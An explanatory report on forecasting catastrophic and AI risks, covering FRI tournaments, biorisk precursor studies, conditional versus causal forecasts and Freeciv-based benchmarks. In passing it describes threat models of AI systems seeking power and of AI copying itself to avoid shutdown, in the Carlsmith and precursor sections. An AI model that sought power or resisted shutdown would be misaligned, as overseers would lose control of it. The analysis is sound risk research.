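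There would also be few independent tests. A model with a 1930 training cutoff could answer a thousand questions about Europe in 1950, but most of the answers would depend on whether there had been another great war. Researchers could add tests by using several cutoffs and regions, but all of them would draw on the same history.

Poor results would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1930 than modern models train on, and Ranke-4B has only 4 billion parameters. Such a model might forecast badly because forecasting decades ahead is impossible or because the model is too weak. A good result would be more informative if the researchers had kept later knowledge out of the model, because a modern AI forecaster would have far more evidence about its own time and could probably do at least as well.

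## Estimating the probability of catastrophes

Forecasts of unemployment in 2030 can eventually be scored, but forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 cannot be scored in time to help people today decide whom to believe. If extinction occurred, nobody would be left to score them at all. Experts and superforecasters have still made such forecasts, and their estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of about six to eight.

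### The 2022 tournament's estimates

FRI's 2022 tournament asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe (the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years) or extinction (a world population below 5,000). Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with FRI, gives the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
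|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The relative gap is widest for 2030, the nearest date, where the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, higher than their estimate for AI, but they considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

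It is unclear how much of the gap reflects knowledge of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that some people expect more disasters in general. The two groups also differed in their involvement with effective altruism, a movement that has worried about AI for years. According to a passage from the full report quoted by a commenter on the announcement, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

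The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. When FRI asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee thought, plausibly, that the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, but even a much smaller effect could account for an eightfold gap.

### Why debate barely narrowed the gap

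According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good forecasts. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note that this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing the same clues. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because no outcome would embarrass them for decades. They report in support that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. Those participants could still be right about the risk, even if they misjudged how worried others were.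 The lack of feedback would also have made it easy for superforecasters to keep their own views.

Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane reasons. One waited more than a week for most replies and by then had forgotten the arguments. Another doubted that anyone could settle such complicated disagreements in comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

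The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more intensive discussion, including video calls. It recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments.

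Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Both groups also gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. But the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar probabilities to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

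Forecasters who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe may still agree on what to do about it. In surveys during the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. One sceptic in the later project thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. That is true of any measure whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks even at 1%, but not of measures with very large drawbacks, such as a long halt to AI development.

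### What outcomes can teach about rare events

The groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions that have resolved, so this accuracy doesn't help us choose between them. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared individuals' accuracy with their views on long-term risks and found that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that no connection exists, because 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly, and this noise pulls correlations toward zero.

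More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a "yes" would bring the superforecasters a penalty of 6.6 bits and the experts 3.5. It would strengthen the case that superforecasters expect too little from AI, but would be little evidence of whether such an AI system would kill anyone.

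Forecasts of catastrophes themselves are much harder to score. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events, and another gives each event a 0.1% chance. The table shows how many events would happen if each forecaster were right.

| Number of events that happen | Chance if each has a 1% probability | Chance if each has a 0.1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% |
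| One | 37% | 9% |
| Two or more | 26% | 0.5% |

If nothing happens, the result favours the lower forecast by only about 2.5 to 1. Rejecting a 1% probability at the usual 5% level would take about 300 questions without an event. Insurers have that many separate cases for house fires, but nobody has them for AI catastrophes, which all depend on the same technology and would happen in the same world.

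Scoring rules can't make up for the lack of cases. If the right probability is 1% and a forecaster reports 0.1%, the error raises her expected Brier penalty by 0.009², or 0.000081, and her expected logarithmic penalty by 0.020 bits, or about 0.014 with natural logarithms. Almost all of the logarithmic increase comes from the rare occasions when the event happens, so it is a less clear signal than its size suggests. If she makes the same error on 100 independent events, there is a 37% chance that none of them occurs, and she then gets a better score under both rules than a forecaster who reported 1%.

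Many AI forecasters cannot report very low probabilities, because their developers cap extreme forecasts to improve tournament scores. A lower limit of 2%, like the one in Murphy's agent, would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction into 2%, close to the experts' 3%. The limit would mislead the finance ministry, whose threshold for buying backups is also 2%. A reported 2% could mean 1.9%, when the backups are nearly worth their price, or 0.01%, when they are a waste of money. Developers who want to forecast catastrophes should record the uncapped probability, even if they submit a capped one to a tournament.

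### Precursor events and biological risk

Because catastrophes are so rare, researchers have looked for indirect ways to check estimates of their probability. One way, used in FRI's conditional trees, is to forecast events that should come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system gaining a dangerous skill.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the most detailed example. In this 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They also estimated how the risk would change if language models gained various abilities.

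| Situation | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The experts judged that together these would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The outcome is unlikely to show whether they were right, because there will probably be no epidemic in 2028 whether the risk is 0.4% or 1.25%.

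Forecasts about the troubleshooting test, by contrast, could be checked almost immediately. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on other benchmarks.

A second precursor pointed the other way. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from summer 2025, with biosecurity restrictions removed from some of the models. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

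| Group | Predicted success with the internet alone | Predicted success with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. But it suggests that 27% was far too high for those models. Evidently, a model could do well on a virology test without being much help to a beginner in the lab.

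After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change is reasonable, because an attacker would still have to want a pandemic, obtain the materials, make a virus that spreads and release it, and the trial tested only part of one of those steps. Newer models have also overtaken the ones it tested. The forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%.

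Forecasters may not react to an event as they expect to, though. In the 2025 study, the median expert thought that the annual risk would rise to 1.5% if a model passed the virology test. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after o3 had passed, and the median was 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups were mostly or entirely different people, and some in the second group may not have known about o3. Still, if a government had planned to act once a model passed, assuming that the risk would then be 1.5%, few forecasters would have agreed with its estimate.

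A precursor also can't settle a disagreement if both sides have already taken it into account. In the 2023 project, one of the best indicators was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

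### Forecasting other people's forecasts

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. FRI could score this second set of predictions as soon as the tournament ended, without waiting for 2100. The reasoning is that if a group thinks carefully, its median should be fairly close to the truth, so anyone who wants to predict that median should think carefully too.

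The method tests how well participants know the group's opinion. If the superforecasters' median probability of extinction is 0.38%, a participant who predicts 0.38% gets the highest score, even if the right probability is 3%. Someone who thinks the probability is 3% can also score well if they predict the superforecasters' median accurately. A low score therefore shows that a participant misjudged the group's opinion, which is at most indirect evidence that they misjudged the risk.

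The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction.

| Group | AI extinction by 2100, all members | AI extinction by 2100, top fifth by reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

If high scorers are also better at long-range forecasting, the true risk is probably nearer the lower figures. Hadshar cites some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether they do over decades. The top-scoring fifth of the AI experts was also only five people. The superforecasters outscored the experts overall only because they were better at predicting one another; they were no better at predicting the experts. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so they may have scored well because they knew their colleagues.

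### Checking for contradictions

A forecaster's probabilities must also be consistent with one another. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, as must the probabilities of any complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. An outage of more than a week can't be more likely than an outage of more than three days, because any outage that lasts more than a week also lasts more than three days. Researchers can immediately check whether forecasts follow these rules, however rare the event.

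Such checks can expose assumptions that a single number hides. The 78 superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.225% during it. In the survey, they put it at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. If one person held both views, the chance of its arriving by 2070 could be at most 0.225/1, or 22.5%. Anyone who thinks it more likely than that has to raise the first number or lower the second. (The figures are medians, and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently, so this is not proof that any individual was inconsistent.)

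AI forecasters often fail these tests because they usually answer each question separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026), a study done at Bridgewater, tests a way to correct this. For each question from ForecastBench, a language model wrote related questions, including ones about the opposite event, a list of alternatives, and a chain of broader and narrower events. A system using GPT-5.1 forecast all of them. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and their reasoning and revise each one. On 1,587 test questions, the revisions removed 82–90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

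Most of that gain came from the reasoning. Supplying only the probabilities improved the score by 2.7%. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster, which also takes extra computing, improved the score by 6.6%.

Consistency by itself does not make forecasts accurate. In the same tests, a language model that reconciled the forecasts without any training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. A forecaster who gives extinction a 90% chance and survival a 10% chance is consistent even if the true risk is much lower. Consistency checks can show that at least one of a forecaster's numbers is wrong, but they can't identify which or confirm that the numbers are right.

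### Breaking a risk into steps

A catastrophe that nobody has seen may depend on steps that people understand better. Carlsmith, the researcher whose judgment settles one of FRI's questions, used this approach for the risk of AI systems that seek power. Hadshar lists his estimates of four steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and understand strategy (65%).
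- There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that would (40%).
- Some systems in use then seek power and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion (65%).

Multiplying gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135, or about 14%. His estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2070, which requires much greater damage, was 5%.

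The list of steps makes disagreements easier to locate. Two people whose overall estimates are 14% and 2% may find that they disagree only about the third step, and could then look for evidence about it. Some steps can also be observed, such as the first, which people will know by 2070 either happened or didn't.

However, small errors in each estimate can produce a large error in their product. If Carlsmith's estimates were each 10 percentage points too low, the right answer would be 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75, or 25%. If they were each 10 points too high, it would be 6%. A 10-point error is hard to notice in any one step, but these two totals differ by a factor of four. Adding steps can make the error larger. A forecaster who overestimates each of six steps by a fifth will get a total about three times the correct value, since 1.2⁶ is 2.99. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly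 cancel out and the total would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5, but general optimism or pessimism about AI would push every estimate in the same direction.

Forecasters can also forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose four safeguards each fail in 10% of attacks. If the failures are unrelated, all four fail in 0.01% of attacks. But an attacker skilled enough to defeat the first safeguard will probably find the others easier too. If each of the remaining three then fails half the time, all four fail in 0.10 × 0.5³, or 1.25%, of attacks, which is 125 times as high. As with the forecast about respiratory infections, the estimate will also be too low if the catastrophe can happen by a route that isn't on the list.

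### AI forecasters and small probabilities

People already ask AI forecasters about catastrophes. The writer Richard Hanania and a Metaculus director used the company's Autocast tool during a livestream to ask whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. A system will produce a number for this question as readily as for one about next month's oil price.

The average scores on ForecastBench and FutureEval don't show whether that number can be trusted. Many of ForecastBench's market questions have prices close to 0% or 100%, but an average Brier score barely changes if a system reports 0.1% when it should have reported 1%. Yuan and colleagues' study has the same limitation because it also measured accuracy with an average Brier score. Forecasting of low probabilities is neglected for human forecasters too. In the discussion of the 2022 tournament, the FRI employee said it was very little studied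 and that FRI had begun a project on it.

AI forecasters make it more feasible to test small probabilities directly, because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Researchers could collect 10,000 unrelated events that a system gives about a 0.5% chance, such as a particular company going bankrupt within a month. If the system is well calibrated, about 50 of them should happen, give or take 14. If 100 happen, the system's probabilities are half what they should be.

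The questions would have to be resolved almost without error. FutureSearch's system for writing and resolving questions makes mistakes on roughly 5% of them. If only 0.5% of the 10,000 questions were wrongly resolved "yes", they would add 50 false events and make a well-calibrated system look wrong by a factor of two. Good results would also show only that the system can forecast rare but familiar events. A system can work out a base rate for bankruptcies because companies go bankrupt every month, but it would have no base rate for an AI-caused catastrophe. Still, if a system failed this test, there would be little reason to trust its forecasts about extinction.

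### The size of the loss

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, has a more basic objection to this kind of forecasting. Forecasters answer yes-or-no questions about whether a loss will exceed some threshold, but the people who bear the loss also care how far it exceeds it. In wars, pandemics and financial crises, a few enormous cases account for most of the total loss. He and Tetlock set out this distinction in a 2013 paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*.

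Suppose that two kinds of cyberattack each have a 1% chance of causing losses above $10 billion. The first kind damages equipment that a country can replace, so losses above the threshold average $12 billion. Losses from the second kind can spread from hospitals to banks to power stations, and the chance of a loss greater than x billion dollars is

P(loss > x) = 1% × (10/x)^1.2, for x above 10.

For this distribution, the average loss above the threshold is 1.2/(1.2 − 1) times the threshold, or $60 billion. A forecast of 1% is correct for both attacks, but the second costs five times as much on average. If the exponent were 1 or less instead of 1.2, the average would be infinite, and nobody could work out how much protection was worth buying from the probability of crossing the threshold.

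Tetlock, Lu and Mellers later replied to Taleb and his co-workers in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They pointed out that they had never claimed their tournaments measured the size of extreme losses, and that people can both improve probability estimates and prepare for systemic shocks. This is a fair defence of the tournaments, but it doesn't justify treating success in them as proof of skill at forecasting catastrophes.

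Forecasters can partly meet the objection by asking about several thresholds. For the second kind of attack, the right answers would be 1% for losses above $10 billion, 0.06% above $100 billion and 0.004% above $1 trillion. For the first kind, the probability would be practically zero for losses above $100 billion. The ministry could then see that the two attacks need different amounts of protection. But most of the difference lies in the probabilities of 0.06% and below, which forecasters have the least chance of checking.

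## Forecasting what a policy would change

To judge whether a policy would make an AI-run attack less likely, a government needs two probabilities, one with the policy and one without. Suppose a finance ministry is deciding whether to support rules requiring AI companies to guard their models more closely. The rules would cost $500 million, and an attack would cost $50 billion with or without them. Since 1% of $50 billion is $500 million, the rules are worth having only if they cut the probability of an attack by more than one percentage point, for example from 4% to below 3%. Most forecasts give a single probability that already takes into account what the government might do, so the ministry can't use them to work out how much the rules would reduce the risk.

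Forecasters often try to fill this gap with a pair of conditional forecasts, giving the probability of an attack if the rules pass and if they do not. A conditional forecast estimates how often harm follows in situations where rules pass, while a causal forecast estimates how likely harm would be if someone imposed the rules on the present situation. The two can differ a lot, because governments may pass rules in response to conditions that also affect the risk of harm. In the Federation of American Scientists interview *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey*, Dempsey said Metaculus's conditional method "will make the relative expected value of various policy actions unmistakably clear", which is too optimistic given this difference.

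### How a common cause misleads

In a hypothetical set of 100 years, half have a visible AI accident. New rules pass in 80% of the years with an accident and 40% of the others. Serious harm follows in 70% of the years with an accident and 20% of the others, whether or not rules pass.

| Kind of year | Years with rules | Harm follows | Years without rules | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 40 | 28 (70%) | 10 | 7 (70%) |
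| No accident | 20 | 4 (20%) | 30 | 6 (20%) |
| All | 60 | 32 (53%) | 40 | 13 (33%) |

Harm follows 53% of the years with rules and 33% of the years without them, although the rules have no effect on it. Both figures are correct conditional forecasts. An official who took the 21-point difference (before rounding) as the effect of the rules would reject them as dangerous. The difference arises because accidents make both rules and harm more likely. Two-thirds of the years with rules had an accident, compared with a quarter of the years without.

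Forecasting separately for years after an accident and for other years removes the error. The risk is 70% after an accident and 20% in other years, with or without rules. To average across all years, the forecaster should weight the two kinds of year by how common they are overall. Each makes up half of all years, so the average risk is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%, both with rules and without.

If nobody recorded the accidents, only the bottom row of the table would remain. Rules that raised the risk from 33% to 53% would produce the same row, so the data couldn't distinguish harmful rules from useless ones. More years of data would only make the two percentages more precise. Incomplete records would help a little. If they listed a random half of the accidents, the same calculation would still show an apparent effect of 13 points.

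A common cause can also hide a real benefit. If the rules cut the risk after an accident from 70% to 39% and changed nothing in other years, both conditional forecasts would be about 33%. FutureSearch's customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, says that nearly identical forecasts mean the condition is irrelevant to the outcome. Following the guide here would lead a government to drop rules that prevent almost half of the harm after accidents.

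Real policies and their outcomes have many common causes, and AI systems can consider more of them than people can. FRI researchers told Astral Codex Ten that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, so forecasting each with and without a policy would take 2,048 forecasts, or about $16,000 at FutureSearch's price of $8 per forecast. At least one company does something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. This method would fail if the list of circumstances left out an important common cause. It could also fail if the list included something the policy changes. For example, if rules work by making companies monitor their models, comparing only years with equal monitoring would make the rules look useless.

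### The branch that never happens

A conditional prediction market could sell a contract that pays $1 if the rules pass and harm follows, and refunds buyers if the rules do not pass. A second contract would do the same for the case without rules. In the example above, a well-informed trader who knew that the rules do nothing, but not whether there would be an accident, would still pay up to 53 cents for the first contract and 33 cents for the second. Competition between traders would push prices toward these misleading figures.

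Once the legislature decides, the market on the option it chose settles on the outcome, and traders in the other get their money back. Nobody learns what would have happened under the other option, so traders don't lose money for misjudging it. Researchers can still score the conditional forecasts whose conditions came true, across many questions. These scores show whether harm occurred as often as forecast after rules were adopted, but not whether the rules caused it.

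Assigning the policy at random would solve the problem. If a government drew lots to decide which hospitals had to follow new security rules, the hospitals with and without the rules would on average have the same history of accidents, so the conditional and causal forecasts would match. A government can do this for a pilot scheme but hardly for a national law.

An AI system will forecast both branches without needing traders or refunds, but the forecast for the branch that doesn't happen still can't be checked. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok write imaginary reports of American statistics for 2025 under Kamala Harris and under Donald Trump. All three models projected better outcomes under Harris. Trump won, so the forecasts for a Harris administration can never be compared with real statistics. The difference between the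 projections could come from the two candidates' policies or from the opinions in the models' training data.

A reader can also mistake a sensible conditional forecast for a causal one. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an event caused mainly by AI that does more than $1 billion of damage. The model's forecast was 62% if US legislation paused the training of frontier models before the end of 2026, and 8% if not. It gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of passing, and its reasoning was that a great shock would probably have to come first, which would also make the damage likely. The forecast did not imply that a pause would cause the damage. It would be hard to score even as a conditional forecast, because on average only one in 67 conditions with a 1.5% chance would come true.

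FutureSearch's remedy is to tell its forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome of each option, including other people's reactions. The company says this works if a specific person supplies the relevant context and will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse. The ministry's purchase of backups would roughly meet these conditions. The context matters because, without it, the AI system might suspect that the ministry was buying because of a secret warning, and would then raise its forecast of an attack. A pause passed by Congress doesn't meet the conditions, and FutureSearch says it did not fix that example.

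The instruction probably helps, and the system's explanation may show whether it has treated the decision as evidence about other conditions. But FutureSearch's only evidence is its own reading of such explanations and its forecaster's record on ordinary questions, and it gives no scores for causal forecasts. Asking an AI system avoids the practical problems of conditional markets, but plausible forecasts with and without the policy can obscure the fact that only one of the two outcomes will ever be observed.

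### Tests of conditional forecasts

AI systems may not even be good at conditional forecasts, which are easier to check. FRI tested them about a year before Astral Codex Ten's November 2026 article and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed to partly misunderstand the concept. The article gives no figures for the gap. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found a related weakness in models of that period. A superforecaster had written a prompt based on conditional odds ratios, which express how much one event changes the odds of another, and it made the models' forecasts significantly less accurate. This is weaker evidence, since that particular prompt may have been at fault.

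Models have improved a lot since then. The researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually as models became more capable. They thought AI systems were still worse at it than top superforecasters, but they would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. FRI is working on a benchmark that should measure this better within a few months.

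Other evidence is scarce. A FutureSearch developer wrote in *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* (June 2026) that, as far as they could tell, nobody had ever evaluated the accuracy of conditional forecasts. The developer had used AI to answer 33 questions about a US restriction on Anthropic's Claude Fable model, some of them conditional on the government's motive. Such a condition is easier to interpret than a future law because the motive is already a fact, even if outsiders do not know it. The developer recommends that AI systems condition forecasts only on present facts or on decisions the user can make immediately.

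Cassi, whose system led ForecastBench in August, is more confident. According to Astral Codex Ten, the company said in November 2026 that it was pretty confident in its conditional forecasts and already sold them to institutions. The blog gives no accuracy figures. These sales show demand, but the customers may have no better way to check the forecasts than anyone else. The record that the Forecasting Research Institute published for Cassi in July covers ordinary questions, and even on those Dominus found no clear lead over the market price.

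Cassi could support its claim by publishing several hundred forecasts whose conditions each had about an even chance of coming true. It could then score roughly half of them and compare their accuracy with that of its ordinary forecasts on similar subjects.

### Replaying a strategy game

FRI can observe both branches, but only in a simulated world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and give AI systems a report on it. The systems then forecast, for example, whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

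For a causal question, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy continue. They write the causal probability as P(Y | do(X)) to distinguish it from the conditional probability P(Y | X), with "do" meaning that someone has imposed X. Both versions of the game have the same history up to turn 60, so an earlier accident or war can't explain why they diverge. Chance can still make them diverge, because the game uses random numbers. As an extension, they suggest running each version many times, which would average out the effect of chance.

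In their pilots, the researchers switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They tested nine models. On average, each model's forecasts for the altered games were more accurate when it was told about the change.

Lee and colleagues also ran a check with a tenth model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing, so conditional wording alone did not make its forecasts less accurate. When the condition was a switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than if it had always answered 50%. They describe these pilots as demonstrations, not as a full test.

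Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test on a modified version of the same game, with eleven mostly newer models and eleven kinds of change. They scored the predicted size of the effects as

1 − (total error in the predicted effects)/(total size of the real effects).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If extra gold leads to four more cities and a model predicts ten more, the score is 1 − 6/4 = −0.5. In the main set of games, every model scored below zero, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b, so each would have made smaller errors by predicting no effect. Most still predicted the direction of effects better than chance.

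The models tended to overreact. They moved their forecasts about as much after trivial changes as after real ones. Even when they got the direction right, 17–35% of their predictions were more than twice the size of the real effect. Skill at ordinary forecasting only loosely predicted skill at causal forecasting. GLM-5.3 ranked first at forecasting quantities in unaltered games and second at forecasting the size of effects, but only eighth at forecasting their direction.

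Knowledge of the game helped a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 by itself and +0.13 with tools and a manual that covered the game's rules and patterns from other games. The researchers estimate that even a perfect forecaster would score only about +0.39 because of the game's randomness.

### From Freeciv to politics

Freeciv resembles politics in some ways. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion paper to FRI's, notes that forecasters see only part of the game's state and that wars, conquests and regime changes interrupt its trends. Astral Codex Ten argues that the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in both.

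There is little evidence for this yet. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between models' overall scores in the game and their results on real-world forecasting leaderboards. But the overall scores combine several skills, and those leaderboards don't measure causal forecasting. Li and colleagues also warn that success in the game does not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

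Freeciv's civilizations follow programmed rules, whereas companies may lobby against a law, find ways around it or move abroad before it takes effect. A manual for Congress could not be as reliable as the one that helped GPT-5.6 Sol. The game also makes one part of the task too easy. When researchers turn a civilization into a republic, nothing in the game has prompted the change, so the AI system doesn't have to separate the effects of the change from the effects of whatever led to it. To test whether it can, FRI would also need questions about civilizations that became republics by themselves, which the June 2026 release did not include.

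Experiments on people give more direct evidence. For example, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected language models to help novices in the laboratory trial described in the previous section, but the results showed no sign that the models helped.

AI systems have had mixed results in forecasting such experiments. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested AI forecasts of 3,068 effects from 39 papers and concluded that they can provide useful starting estimates for policy. But *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that models that imitate people's answers about climate change equally well can differ in how accurately they predict what would change those answers. Choosing prompts that produced more realistic answers made the predicted effects less accurate. A company's simulated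 voters could therefore pass a test of realism and still give wrong predictions of how a policy would change opinion.

Surprising policy effects may be especially hard for AI models to predict, and governments need more help with these than with obvious ones. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on 40 published policy evaluations. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their accuracy by 26.7 points when the effect was obvious but by only 13.8 points when it was counter-intuitive, even though they had probably seen the studies in training.

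When nobody has randomised a policy, researchers can score forecasts against an estimate of what would have happened without it. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for five policies affecting the crowdsourced fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo. AI systems and 12 people predicted whether activity would be above, below or close to a projection based on data from before each policy. But if an unrelated scandal drew people to the site in the same weeks, the projection would be too low, and a forecaster who correctly said the policy had no effect would be marked wrong.

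## Getting forecasts used in decisions

A correct forecast of a policy's effects helps a government only if officials use it. Governments have run forecasting programmes for years, but the organisers mostly count forecasts and rank forecasters. They seldom publish what officials did with the forecasts.

### What officials did with earlier forecasts

In April 2020 the British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament meant to improve its intelligence analysis. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that 1,300 forecasters, many from the 41 government departments involved, made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year, or about eight each. In October 2020, their forecasts suggested that the risk from jihadists in Mozambique was greater than officials had thought, which later proved true. The forecasts prompted others to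 look more closely at the risk, but there is no report of a decision that followed, such as assigning more analysts or changing advice to travellers.

Cosmic Bazaar later worked with INFER, a programme that supported the US government and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. INFER (2023) announced that the two programmes would put identical questions on science and technology to their forecasters and compare the results. INFER ranked participants by accuracy on these questions, which covered biofuels, AI and the future of the internet. The ranking helps to identify good forecasters, but it doesn't measure whether officials used their forecasts.

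Metaculus designed the AI Pathways project to support US policymakers. In 2023 it and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, held a two-day workshop to identify policies that would reduce that risk. About 20 experts and Pro Forecasters took part, and five or six of them answered each question. Their median forecast of the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. With so few people answering, one or two of them changing their minds could move a median by that much. Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". It did not report that the workshop had changed any decision.

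There is even less evidence about how decision-makers use AI forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic has worked for the British government, but gives no details of what the company forecast or how officials used it.

The lack of public examples doesn't prove that forecasts had no effect on decisions, because governments have good reasons for secrecy. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, makes this point in his *Comment on "Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it"*. He says FRI has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and advised senior US national security officials, but that he can't share the details.

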